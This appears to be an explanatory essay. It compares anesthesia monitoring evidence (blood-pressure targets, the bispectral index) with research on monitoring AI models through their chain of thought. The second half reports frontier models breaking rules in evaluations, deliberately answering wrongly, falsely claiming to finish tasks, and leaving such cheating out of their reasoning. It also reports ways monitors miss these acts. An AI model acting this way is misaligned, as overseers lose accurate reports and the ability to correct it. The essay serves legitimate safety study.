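Anesthetists disagree about how low a patient's blood pressure can safely fall, though they agree about what to do when the carbon dioxide trace is flat. The ASA's monitoring standards set no limit, and most anesthetists try to keep the mean arterial pressure above 60 or 65 mmHg, figures that come from hospital records. Researchers later ran experiments on whether keeping the pressure higher protects patients, and most found no benefit. The bispectral index, a reading computed from brain waves, has a more basic problem because it is supposed to show how unconscious a patient is, and nobody can measure unconsciousness directly.

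### Where the 65 mmHg limit comes from

*Relationship between intraoperative mean arterial pressure and clinical outcomes after noncardiac surgery* (2013) draws on the records of 33,330 operations at the Cleveland Clinic. Kidney injury occurred after 7.4 percent of the operations, and heart muscle injury after 2.3 percent. The risk of both began to rise when mean arterial pressure fell below 55 mmHg. Patients who spent one to five minutes below that level had an 18 percent higher risk of kidney injury and a 30 percent higher risk of heart muscle injury than patients who never fell below it. For patients who spent more than 20 minutes below it, the risks were 51 percent and 82 percent higher, respectively.

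The higher figure of 65 comes largely from another Ohio analysis, *Relationship between Intraoperative Hypotension, Defined by Either Reduction from Baseline or Absolute* (2017), which found that the risk of both injuries grew steadily as pressure fell below 65 mmHg, or more than 20 percent below the patient's usual pressure. The two definitions distinguished injured patients from the rest about equally well, so the paper concluded that anesthetists could use a single number without considering the patient's usual pressure.

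Other records suggest that a single blood pressure threshold does not suit every patient. *Preoperative Risk and the Association between Hypotension and Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury* reports that low-risk patients had no extra kidney injuries at any level of blood pressure, while the highest-risk patients had more even when their pressure was only mildly low.

The measurements behind such studies are also less precise than the limits imply. A cuff misses whatever happens between its readings. *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* (Saugel, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial of 306 patients in which a catheter inside an artery detected nearly twice as much low pressure as a cuff did. Catheters can also produce false readings, for instance when someone flushes the line. In the records of 2,988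 anesthetics, 55 percent of patients had a pressure below 50 mmHg when analysts left false readings in, and 24 percent did when they applied one common filter.

Saugel and colleagues, an international panel, recommend keeping mean arterial pressure at 60 mmHg or above in patients at risk. They say that low pressure is clearly linked to injury, but that the extent to which it causes the injury remains largely unknown. Some lower limit must exist, since an organ without blood flow dies. The dispute is about where that limit lies and whether a safety margin above it helps patients.

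### Trials of higher pressure

*Hypotension-Avoidance Versus Hypertension-Avoidance Strategies in Noncardiac Surgery* (Marcucci, Painter and colleagues, 2023) reports on POISE-3, the largest trial, which included 7,490 patients at 110 hospitals in 22 countries. All the patients took medicine for high blood pressure. Anesthesiologists aimed for a mean pressure of at least 80 mmHg in half of them and at least 60 mmHg in the rest. The higher-target group also stopped some of their blood pressure medicine around the time of surgery. Fewer patients in that group had a serious drop in pressure during the operation (19.1 percent against 24.9 percent), but the combined rate of heart injury, stroke, cardiac arrest and death from vascular causes was the same in both groups. The confidence interval is compatible with a reduction of at most 12 percent, while the investigators had planned the trial around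 a reduction of 25 percent.

*The effect of proactive versus reactive treatment of hypotension on postoperative disability*, the protocol of a later trial called PRETREAT, gives two reasons to doubt this result: POISE-3 tested several changes at once, whose effects might have canceled out, and the two groups' pressures differed very little. Marcucci and colleagues also suspect that the difference was too small to matter.

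The BP-CARES trial in China produced a clearer difference in blood pressure between its groups. According to *Intensive vs Conventional Intraoperative Blood Pressure Management on Cardiovascular Events* (2025), the higher target cut the median time below 65 mmHg from eight minutes to one but did not reduce cardiovascular complications. IMPROVE-multi, at 15 German university hospitals, based each patient's target on their average pressure during sleep at night, and that did not help either. PRETREAT set targets of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg according to the patient's risk of low pressure. Veelo reports in *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* that the investigators stopped the trial after 3,247 of a planned 5,000 patients because a benefit had become very unlikely.

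Two trials did find one. INPRESS, a small French trial, kept systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each beat) within 10 percent of its resting value. HISTAP enrolled people aged 60 or older with long-standing high blood pressure who were having major abdominal surgery at 18 Italian centers (Cecconi, Cortegiani and colleagues, 2026, *HIgh versus STAndard blood Pressure target in hypertensive high-risk patients*).

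| Trial | Patients | Higher target (mean pressure unless stated) | Comparison | Complications, higher target | Complications, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPRESS | 298 | Systolic within 10% of resting value | Treat if systolic is under 80 or over 40% below usual | 38% | 52% |
| POISE-3 | 7,490 | 80 or more | 60 or more | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| BP-CARES | 1,477 | 80 or more | 65 or more | 14.5% | 13.6% |
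| IMPROVE-multi | 1,134 | Patient's night-time pressure | 65 or more | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| PRETREAT | 3,247 | 70, 80 or 90 | Usual care | Disability score 17.7 | Disability score 18.2 |
| HISTAP | 630 | 80 or more | 65 or more | 38.1% | 48.9% |

The trials counted different complications, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

INPRESS may have succeeded because its comparison group was treated only at pressures that most anesthetists would already have corrected. That explanation fits HISTAP less well, because its comparison group averaged 77 mmHg, well above the danger zone. But Critical Care Reviews' *HISTAP trial* reports that almost all of the benefit was a reduction in mild or moderate kidney injury. Four patients in each group had severe kidney injury, eight patients died with the higher target and six without it, and heart complications were about equally common. Patients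 with the higher target also received more norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and more blood transfusions.

POISE-3 and BP-CARES do not contradict HISTAP on kidney injury, because their main outcomes did not include it. IMPROVE-multi did include it and found no benefit. *Individualized versus conventional intraoperative blood pressure management among major non-cardiac surgery patients* (Alshammari, Ali and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine trials with 4,017 patients, not including HISTAP. It found no significant effect on kidney injury or death, though delirium was about half as common with individual targets. The pooled figures need checking, because the paper's summary lists the looser BP-CARES target as the treatment and the stricter one as the control.

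A target of 80 mmHg may therefore protect the kidneys of some older patients with high blood pressure, but the evidence for making it a general rule is poor. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) quotes an editorial in which Legrand and colleagues write that the old belief that "higher is better" should be reconsidered. A larger trial, GUARDIAN, is comparing a target of 85 mmHg with routine care in a planned 6,250 patients. TrialX's *The GUARDIAN Trial* lists it as still recruiting.

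### Predicting harm is not the same as preventing it

Low pressure is associated with more injuries in tens of thousands of records, yet raising it helps few patients. One reason is that frail patients are more likely both to have low pressure under anesthesia and to suffer injuries afterwards. Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 frail patients and 1,000 robust ones. Half of the frail patients and a tenth of the robust ones have a spell of low pressure. A fifth of the frail patients and a twentieth of the robust ones later have a kidney injury, regardless of their pressure.

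| | Patients | Kidney injuries | Share injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 600 | 105 | 17.5% |
| No low pressure | 1,400 | 145 | 10.4% |

In these invented figures, low pressure is associated with a 69 percent higher risk of injury even though it causes none. An anesthetist could use low pressure to choose which patients to watch closely after surgery, but correcting it would not prevent injuries. Researchers adjust for age and known illnesses to remove this distortion, but they cannot account for unrecorded frailty. Saugel and colleagues note that a patient's condition before surgery is far more strongly linked to injury than low pressure during surgery is.

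Even where low blood flow really does the damage, a treatment can correct the number without correcting the flow. Leaving aside the small pressure in the veins,

mean arterial pressure = blood flow × resistance of the vessels

If a heart pumps 4 liters a minute against a resistance of 15 units, the pressure is 60 mmHg. If a drug narrows the vessels and raises the resistance to 20, the pressure rises to 80, but the heart still pumps 4 liters. Whether the kidneys get more blood depends on which vessels have narrowed. A patient whose pressure is low because of bleeding needs fluid or blood, and one whose heart is beating too slowly needs a drug that speeds it up. Saugel and colleagues therefore advise anesthetists to treat the cause of the low pressure.

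POISE-3 may also have reduced low blood pressure at the wrong time, since it did so in the operating room but not on the ward. Marcucci and colleagues cite data in which serious low pressure lasted a median of 15 minutes during surgery and 180 minutes afterwards. In an earlier study, only the episodes after surgery predicted heart and vascular complications when the researchers accounted for both periods.

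Treatment can also do harm. In POISE-1, an earlier trial by some of the same investigators, doctors gave patients either metoprolol, which slows the heart, or a placebo. Metoprolol lowered heart rate by 7 beats a minute, as intended, and reduced the risk of a heart attack by 27 percent. But it more than doubled the risk of stroke and raised the risk of death by a third.

In most of these trials, staff in the comparison group were already treating pressures below 60 or 65, so the trials tested only the effect of keeping pressure higher than that. They don't show that anesthetists can ignore a mean pressure of 45. No one has randomly assigned patients to go without treatment at very low pressures, and the case for treating such pressures rests on physiology and the hospital records.

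### Turning brain waves into a number

The bispectral index is meant to measure anesthetic depth, which is less tangible than blood pressure. A strip of electrodes on the forehead records the brain's electrical activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), and a computer turns it into a number from 0, for no detectable activity, to 100, for fully awake. According to *Awareness During Anaesthesia*, the computer combines several features of the signal, some describing its pattern over time and some the frequencies in it. The manufacturer chose and weighted these features by comparing recordings with the behavior of sedated people, and it keeps the exact formula secret. The manufacturer recommends a value between 40 and 60 during surgery.

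The index is supposed to prevent awareness, in which a patient wakes during an operation and remembers it afterwards. *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness Control Study"* (Mashour, Tremper and Avidan, 2009) puts the frequency in the United States at one or two cases per 1,000. Some of these patients develop lasting psychological symptoms. Muscle relaxants, which surgeons often need, make awareness worse and harder to notice because the patient cannot move to signal distress.

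Technicians can check an oximeter against a blood sample, but they have no comparable measurement of consciousness to check the index against. A probe trained to find deception in a language model has the same problem. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as checking whether a patient responds to a voice or interviewing the patient afterwards. But a paralyzed patient can't respond, and people may be awake during surgery and forget it. The best substitute is probably the isolated forearm technique. The anesthetist inflates a cuff on one arm before giving the muscle relaxant, so that the drug doesn't reach the hand, and then asks the patient to squeeze. A squeeze is good evidence of consciousness, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of unconsciousness, since a conscious patient may be unable or unwilling to respond.

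### Low readings in people who were wide awake

Tests on awake volunteers are a rare case in which the person's level of consciousness is known for certain. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* cites an experiment by Messner and colleagues in which a muscle relaxant lowered the index in three people who had received no anesthetic. In 2015 Schuller and colleagues in Australia repeated the test on ten volunteers, using two relaxants. The volunteers stayed conscious throughout, but some of their readings dropped to the mid-40s, within the range recommended for surgery.

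*Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible reasons for such effects. The forehead muscles produce electrical signals, which the electrodes pick up and the formula can count as the fast brain activity of a waking person. A relaxant removes these signals. Alternatively, signals from the muscles may help keep the brain aroused, so that the brain actually becomes quieter when they stop. Both may happen, but the second explanation would not make the volunteers' reading correct, since they were awake even if their brains were less aroused.

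Other influences push the index up. Suxamethonium makes muscles twitch before it paralyzes them, and the index can jump then, just as the anesthetist is about to insert the breathing tube. The anesthetist may then give more anesthetic to a patient who is already unconscious. Electrical interference from warming devices can also disturb the reading. Ketamine makes people unconscious but tends to raise the index, and nitrous oxide hardly changes it. A patient sedated with dexmedetomidine can have a low index but still wake when spoken to.

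### Trials of the index against awareness

B-Aware compared the index with routine care in patients at high risk of awareness. Two cases of awareness occurred with the index and 11 without it. Mashour and colleagues calculate that anesthetists would have to monitor 138 such patients with the index to prevent one case. If the index worked equally well in ordinary patients, the figure would be roughly 600 to 1,200. The result is also fragile because it depends on only 13 cases. If one of the 11 had been in the index group instead, the difference would not have been statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 9 percent of the time.

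Avidan, Palanca and colleagues complain in *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial* (2009) that such monitors had come into wide use despite conflicting trials and a "lack of incisive validation". In B-Unaware and then BAG-RECALL, Avidan's group gave the control patients an alarm too, which sounded if the concentration of anesthetic gas in their breath fell too low. Most operating rooms already measure this concentration. The Michigan study made a similar comparison in a much larger and less selected set of patients.

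| Trial | Patients analyzed | Awareness with the index | Awareness without it | Care in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | 2,463 | 2 | 11 | Routine |
| B-Unaware | 1,941 | 2 | 2 | Gas alarm |
| BAG-RECALL | 5,713 | 7 | 2 | Gas alarm |
| Michigan | 18,836 | 8 | 11 | Gas alarm |

The three trials with a gas alarm had a total of 17 cases of awareness with the index and 15 without it, in groups of about 13,000 patients each. This is a crude sum over different kinds of patients, but it doesn't suggest that the index is better. In B-Aware, the index may well have prevented awareness mainly by alerting anesthetists when a patient was getting too little anesthetic, and a gas alarm does that without measuring brain activity. In B-Unaware, the index rose above 60 in only one of the four definite cases.

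### Does deep anesthesia kill?

A low index might also be a warning, if too much anesthetic harms patients. Several observational studies found that people who spent longer at low values were more likely to die in the following year. These studies have the same weakness as the blood pressure records, because a frail or diseased brain may respond more strongly to an ordinary dose.

The Balanced trial (Short et al., 2019) tested the idea in 6,644 patients aged 60 or older having major surgery. Anesthetists aimed for an index of 50 in half of them and 35 in the other half, and achieved medians of about 47 and 39. Within a year, 6.5 percent of the lightly anesthetized patients and 7.2 percent of the deeply anesthetized ones had died, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 27 percent fewer deaths with lighter anesthesia to 7 percent more. A modest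 benefit from lighter anesthesia therefore remains possible, but the trial gives no good reason to treat a reading of 35 as an emergency.

### The case for keeping the index

Defenders of the index object that the volunteers had no anesthetic in their bodies, whereas the index is meant for patients who do. This objection is fair for ordinary operations, but it is less convincing for the accident that matters most, in which a paralyzed patient receives no anesthetic because a drip has come loose or a vaporizer has run dry.

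The best argument for the bispectral index concerns anesthesia given entirely through a vein, usually with propofol. The patient breathes out no anesthetic gas that an alarm could measure, and the pump displays only an estimate of the drug's concentration, which will be wrong if the drug is leaking instead of reaching the patient. Zhang and colleagues tested the index in 5,228 patients anesthetized this way, in a Chinese trial published in 2011. Awareness occurred in 4 of the patients whose anesthetists followed the index (0.14 percent) and 15 of the others (0.65 percent). As in B-Aware, the comparison was with routine care, but these patients could not have been monitored with a gas alarm instead.

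The index can also help anesthetists avoid giving more drug than necessary. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* (Kumar, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 200 patients. Those monitored with the index received about a quarter less anesthetic gas and were ready to have the breathing tube removed three minutes sooner. No patient in either group was aware during surgery, which is what one would expect among so few patients even without the index.

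Guidelines reflect this mixed evidence. A 2006 ASA advisory recommends against routine use of EEG-based monitors and leaves the decision to the anesthesiologist in each case. In Britain and Ireland, the Association of Anaesthetists recommended in 2021 that anesthetists use one whenever they combine intravenous anesthesia with a muscle relaxant. The alternatives are weakest with this combination, but the relaxant can also lower the monitor's index. Many specialists therefore advise checking the EEG trace and the monitor's display of muscle activity as well as the index.

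### Which tests the two readings pass

Blood pressure measured by a catheter is analytically valid. A cuff is accurate enough for routine use but can miss short episodes. The reading has clinical validity as a predictor because low values are associated with injuries in many large sets of records, although nobody knows how much of the injury they cause. Its utility depends on the threshold. Treating a very low pressure is sensible even without a trial, but raising everyone's target to 80 failed in the largest trial.

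The bispectral index falls short on the first test because it does not consistently measure depth of unconsciousness. The monitor computes the number reliably, but the number can be low in a person who is wide awake. Its clinical validity is partial, because it tracks the effect of common anesthetics such as propofol well enough to guide the dose but can miss the rare patient who is aware. It is more useful than these limits suggest. It seems to prevent awareness when the anesthetist has no other alarm for too little anesthetic, so it is worth having during intravenous anesthesia, but it seems to add little when a gas alarm is already running.

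## The case for a model's written reasoning as a warning signal

The bispectral index turns brain waves into a number that nobody can check directly against consciousness. A language model's chain of thought seems easier to check because it is ordinary text, and it sometimes contains a plan in plain words. A monitor can stop the model in time only if dangerous plans appear in the text and the monitor detects them.

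### Why a model would write down its plans

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organizations, gives two reasons to expect a model's plans to appear in its written reasoning. One is that models need to write in order to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can also flow from earlier pieces of text to later ones, but never back down the stack. A result computed near the top can reach the lower layers again only if the model writes it out and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass at some point through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. The most severe harms, such as an agent copying itself to another computer unnoticed, probably require planning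 of this kind.

Korbak and colleagues propose that, on sufficiently hard tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand it. They call this the externalized reasoning property. They expect the reasoning to be readable because current models learn to write from human text and keep using words much as people do. A model could in principle use words as a private code, but they think current models are unlikely to.

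Their other reason is that a model often states its intentions even when it could do the task without writing anything down. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in chains of thought. Developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer, not its reasoning, so the model has little direct incentive to leave out incriminating thoughts.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may not. They also acknowledge that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with high-stakes work. Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their habit of doing so, which a model might drop if it learned it was being observed. A harmless-looking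 chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of safety on tasks that don't require written reasoning. They recommend this kind of monitoring only as an addition to other methods.

### Three ways to get a ground truth

Nobody can look inside a model and see for certain why it chose an answer, so researchers testing a monitor have to construct cases in which they know what happened. The most extensive attempt is OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports 13 evaluations of three kinds across 24 environments.

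| Kind of evaluation | What the model does | What the monitor looks for | Where the ground truth comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Answers the same question with and without a planted cue | Signs that the cue influenced the answer | The change in the answers when the cue is present |
| Process | Solves a problem with only a few known solutions | The steps of one of those solutions | A correct answer that is hard to guess |
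| Outcome-property | Does a task in which misbehavior shows in the result | Signs of the misbehavior | The result |

A planted cue may be a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, or a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In one test, the cue is a warning that a model with advanced cybersecurity knowledge will not be deployed, which gives the model being tested a reason to fail on purpose. In one chain of thought from this test, the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

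In a typical process evaluation, a model has to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three sets of physical principles that lead to the answer, and the monitor has to find at least one of these sets in the model's reasoning.

The outcome-property evaluations are closest to real oversight. Some use programming tasks that are supposed to be impossible, so a program that passes all the tests must have cheated. In another, the model receives a copy of OpenAI's code and is told to do a realistic task and a malicious side task. The monitor has to look for signs of sabotage without seeing the malicious instruction.

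### The monitorability score

OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying its sensitivity by its specificity, so a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.72. A monitor that never sounds an alarm scores 0, even though it would be right 99 percent of the time if only 1 percent of tasks involved misbehavior. This is why OpenAI does not use simple accuracy.

The score doesn't depend on how common the misbehavior is, so researchers can compare a model that cheats often with one that cheats rarely. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many alarms would be false in live use. It also treats missed cases and false alarms alike. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 also scores 0.72, although it misses half as many dangerous cases as the first monitor and raises twice as many false alarms.

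Planted cues need a more complicated calculation. Suppose a model answers D in 25 of 100 runs without the cue and in 85 of 100 runs with it. The cue must account for at least 60 of the 85 answers, but nobody can tell which 60, because the model would sometimes have chosen D anyway. OpenAI therefore gives the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 60 of the 85. If it flags only 48, its sensitivity counts as 48 ÷ 60 = 0.8. The formula is

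score = sensitivity × √(specificity with the cue × specificity without it)

For the runs without the cue, OpenAI falsely tells the monitor that the cue was present, so the monitor must judge from the reasoning rather than from its instructions. In the process evaluations, a model can use the right method and still get a wrong answer through an arithmetic mistake, so wrong answers are not clear negative cases. OpenAI therefore sets the specificity to 1, which makes the score equal to the sensitivity.

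### Reasoning compared with actions

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI gave some monitors only a model's actions (its tool calls, their results and its final answer), some only its chain of thought, and some everything. Monitors given only actions had poor to middling results, those given only the chain of thought did much better, and those given everything generally did best. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, because its reasoning was the least informative of any model tested, while its actions were relatively informative.

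*Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether a monitor can detect that a model's own values have swayed its answer. It uses the same score and finds a similar gap. Monitors given only the response scored much lower for every model, apparently because the responses rarely disclosed the bias.

Scores also tended to rise when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much initial training computation as the smallest. A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI suggests that a larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Using the smaller model takes more computation and perhaps loses a little ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once,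 so part of the pattern could be chance.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not its reasoning about how to answer. The models' reasoning evidently revealed more than their answers to the user did.

The scores varied a lot between tests. They were very low in a test of whether models side with the user in real-life quarrels. In another test, essential tools or information were missing, and some models lied about having finished the task. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports genuine misses in that test, where the chain of thought showed no sign of the lie. In the other outcome-property evaluations, the researchers attributed every miss they found to wrong labels. The missed lies fit the argument from working memory, because claiming to have finished a job takes no planning.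 But such a false claim can matter a great deal, for instance if the job was a safety check.

### Necessary reasoning that leaves out the reason

Researchers have known for years that a hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this happened because the questions were so easy that the model had already reached an answer internally, and the text only justified it afterwards. They argued that a monitor can rely on the written reasoning when the model needs it to reach the answer.

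*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on hard medical questions. In one task, a small language model chose between ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, which rules out reasoning that merely justified an answer the model already had. They then deleted one fact and compared up to 2,000 answers with it and 2,000 without it. If correct answers were rarer without the fact, it must have contributed to some of them.

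The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and an entry labeled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 percent. Yet the chains of thought almost never gave either as a consideration. Models often repeated all the patient's details at the start, but Bürger and colleagues counted a detail as disclosed only if the reasoning went on to use it. They found similar failures for age and sex in a task with 48 possible diagnoses.

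The patient's sex might still have affected only the model's final answer and not the reasoning before it. To check, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, which the fact biased without ever appearing as a stated reason.

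Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show mathematically why necessary reasoning can be uninformative. For a given prompt, what the reasoning reveals about a model's output splits into two parts:

information about the output = information about the monitored property + information about the rest of the output

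If a model needs its reasoning to do the task, the left side is greater than zero, but the information about the monitored property can still be zero. For example, the reasoning might reveal which method a program will use to sort a list but not whether the program contains a trick to fool the tests.

These results refute the claim that reasoning is monitorable whenever the model needs it. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that long, deliberate plans show up in the text. A patient's sex can influence many small judgments without the model ever discussing it separately, whereas breaking into a server and hiding the evidence probably takes many consecutive steps devoted to that purpose. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when the monitored property needs enough such steps, provided that training hasn't taught the model to hide or garble them, but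 they did not test this. They studied harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Nobody has established how many dedicated steps real misbehavior takes.

### Cheating without comment

UK AISI has seen larger models cheat without being asked to. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit which systems it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model AISI examined sometimes broke these rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models may have cheated more often than AISI measured, because its automated monitor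 may have missed some cases.

The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning before the step where it cheated, because it decides for each action how much to write. Models that did consider whether an action would be cheating sometimes took it anyway. Asking the models afterwards was no more reliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI concludes that neither a model's written reasoning nor its later account is enough to detect cheating.

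The gaps in Opus 4.7's written reasoning are a particular problem for the comparison with anesthesia. An anesthetist treats the absence of carbon dioxide in a patient's breath as an alarm and removes the breathing tube. Missing text cannot serve as such an alarm, because a model that writes only when it sees a need will presumably also write nothing before many harmless steps.

An outside monitor also depends on what the developer discloses. Several developers give customers only summaries of their models' reasoning, and AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to theirs.

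### How supporters answer

Many of the rule-breaking steps were simple, such as searching for a published solution. These steps don't require a long plan, so the argument from working memory gives no reason to expect the model to write about them. AISI also found the cheating with an automated monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions, and OpenAI recommends monitoring both. The tests are therefore strong evidence against relying on the reasoning alone, but they don't show that it adds nothing. AISI did not report how many cases the same monitor would have caught from the actions alone.

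Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a chain of thought can be useful without being a complete record. They give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows arithmetic can still follow the calculation. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a full account of the model's thinking, but it doesn't help when the monitor could not have guessed the missing part, such as the influence of a patient's sex on a diagnosis.

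Developers can also make models write longer reasoning, since they partly control its length. Supporters see monitoring this reasoning as one layer of defense among several. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, takes this view in its *Issue Brief* (2026), which acknowledges that monitoring will miss harms that need no complex reasoning.

Supporters of relying more on written reasoning acknowledge that more evidence is needed. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines what a developer would need for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One requirement is testing which dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If it cannot carry out a serious attack that way, its written reasoning becomes much stronger evidence. Developers would have to repeat these tests for each new model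 because several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Some critics doubt that the reasoning would add much even then. The Stanford professor Chris Potts has argued that in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, reasoning monitors would have supplied only "low-precision, redundant signals" compared with ordinary monitoring of the computer systems. A network alarm can detect a break-in whether or not the agent wrote about it, but only once the agent has begun to act. It also doesn't help detect a false report or a deliberately wrong answer, and the reasoning is most valuable in cases like these, where the actions look innocent.

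### Does the score measure monitorability?

An oximeter is analytically valid if its readings agree with blood samples. By the same standard, the monitorability score is valid if it shows how well a monitor can recognize misbehavior from a model's reasoning, which it does only partly.

The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that clear reasoning in French would get a low score from a monitor that cannot process French. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a monitor can fail. It may misread the reasoning and so wrongly predict what the model will do, or it may predict the output correctly but fail to recognize that the output is harmful. A low score can reflect either error, or a chain of thought that lacks the necessary information. OpenAI used only its own models as monitors, and it concedes that these may understand the reasoning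 of other OpenAI models unusually well. Its comparison with competitors' models is therefore weaker than its comparison of reasoning with actions.

Tests with planted cues can overstate a monitor's sensitivity. In the example with 85 answers of D, a monitor scores 100 percent if it flags 60. In the best case, those are the 60 that the cue caused. In the worst case, the monitor flags the 25 answers that the model would have given anyway and only 35 of the others, so it catches 35 of 60, or 58 percent. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that OpenAI's figure is an upper limit on the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor detects, and derive the matching lower limit. OpenAI's researchers published equivalent limits in October 2026. The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. On one task, a training method raised a model's score by 12 points according to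 the upper limit but lowered it by 6 according to the lower one.

Many cues also change the model's answers too little to be usable. A 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open*, reports an attempt to run OpenAI's hint test on three versions of a DeepSeek model. Depending on the version, only two to six of 500 mathematics problems passed OpenAI's filter every time. The problems that pass differ between models, so two scores from the same test may be based on different questions.

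When a test yields few usable cases, chance can look like a trend. During one model's training, OpenAI found that monitorability appeared to fall on the test that gives models a reason to fail on purpose. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The model had almost stopped failing on purpose, so the monitor was losing marks for not detecting deliberate failures that were no longer happening. They now use 60 percent of the runs to decide whether a cue has a real effect, calculate the score from the rest, and report no score when too few problems qualify.

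Outcome-property evaluations avoid planted cues, but their labels can be wrong. OpenAI creates many of its "impossible" programming tasks by taking a known solution and demanding one that is several times shorter or faster. In one case, the known solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a genuine solution in 93. In a version with a time limit and an instruction not to cheat, it passed all the tests in 14 of 125 attempts, and the critics judged all 14 programs honest. OpenAI's rule would label them as cheating and penalize a monitor for correctly not flagging them.

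Other cases are hard to label. In one, the model treated a 20-character limit as a typing error, changed it to 2,000 and solved the problem. The critics lean toward calling this cheating but admit that it is debatable. When they switched from the broadest definition of cheating to the strictest, a score closely related to OpenAI's rose by about 17 points in the tests with length limits, although the monitor and the reasoning had not changed.

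*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simpler check that doesn't require examples of misbehavior. A language model grades each chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These grades could show that a model's reasoning is becoming garbled or sparse, but not that a monitor would catch a dangerous plan, since a legible chain of thought can still leave the plan out.

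Much of OpenAI's suite has the same gap, because it does not establish clinical validity, or whether a signal predicts harm. A model that reports a professor's hint may not report a plan to sabotage its developer's code. OpenAI hopes that results on harmless tasks will carry over to harmful ones and has found some correlation between the two in current models, but it says that how well the harmless tasks predict real failures is an open question. The question is becoming more pressing as misbehavior in tests gets rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which leaves researchers with fewer real cases for testing monitors. The LessWrong critics would like AI companies to release records of actual incidents for this purpose but doubt that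 the companies will agree.

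## The case for probes that read a model's internal activity

A model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning, as the models that cheated in UK AISI's tests often did, but it still has to do some computation to carry the plan out. Probes take their input from that computation. If a model's activations differ consistently between lies and honest answers, a probe could catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Probes have done this very well in some tests and failed badly in others, and much of the research since 2025 has been about why.

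### Building a probe

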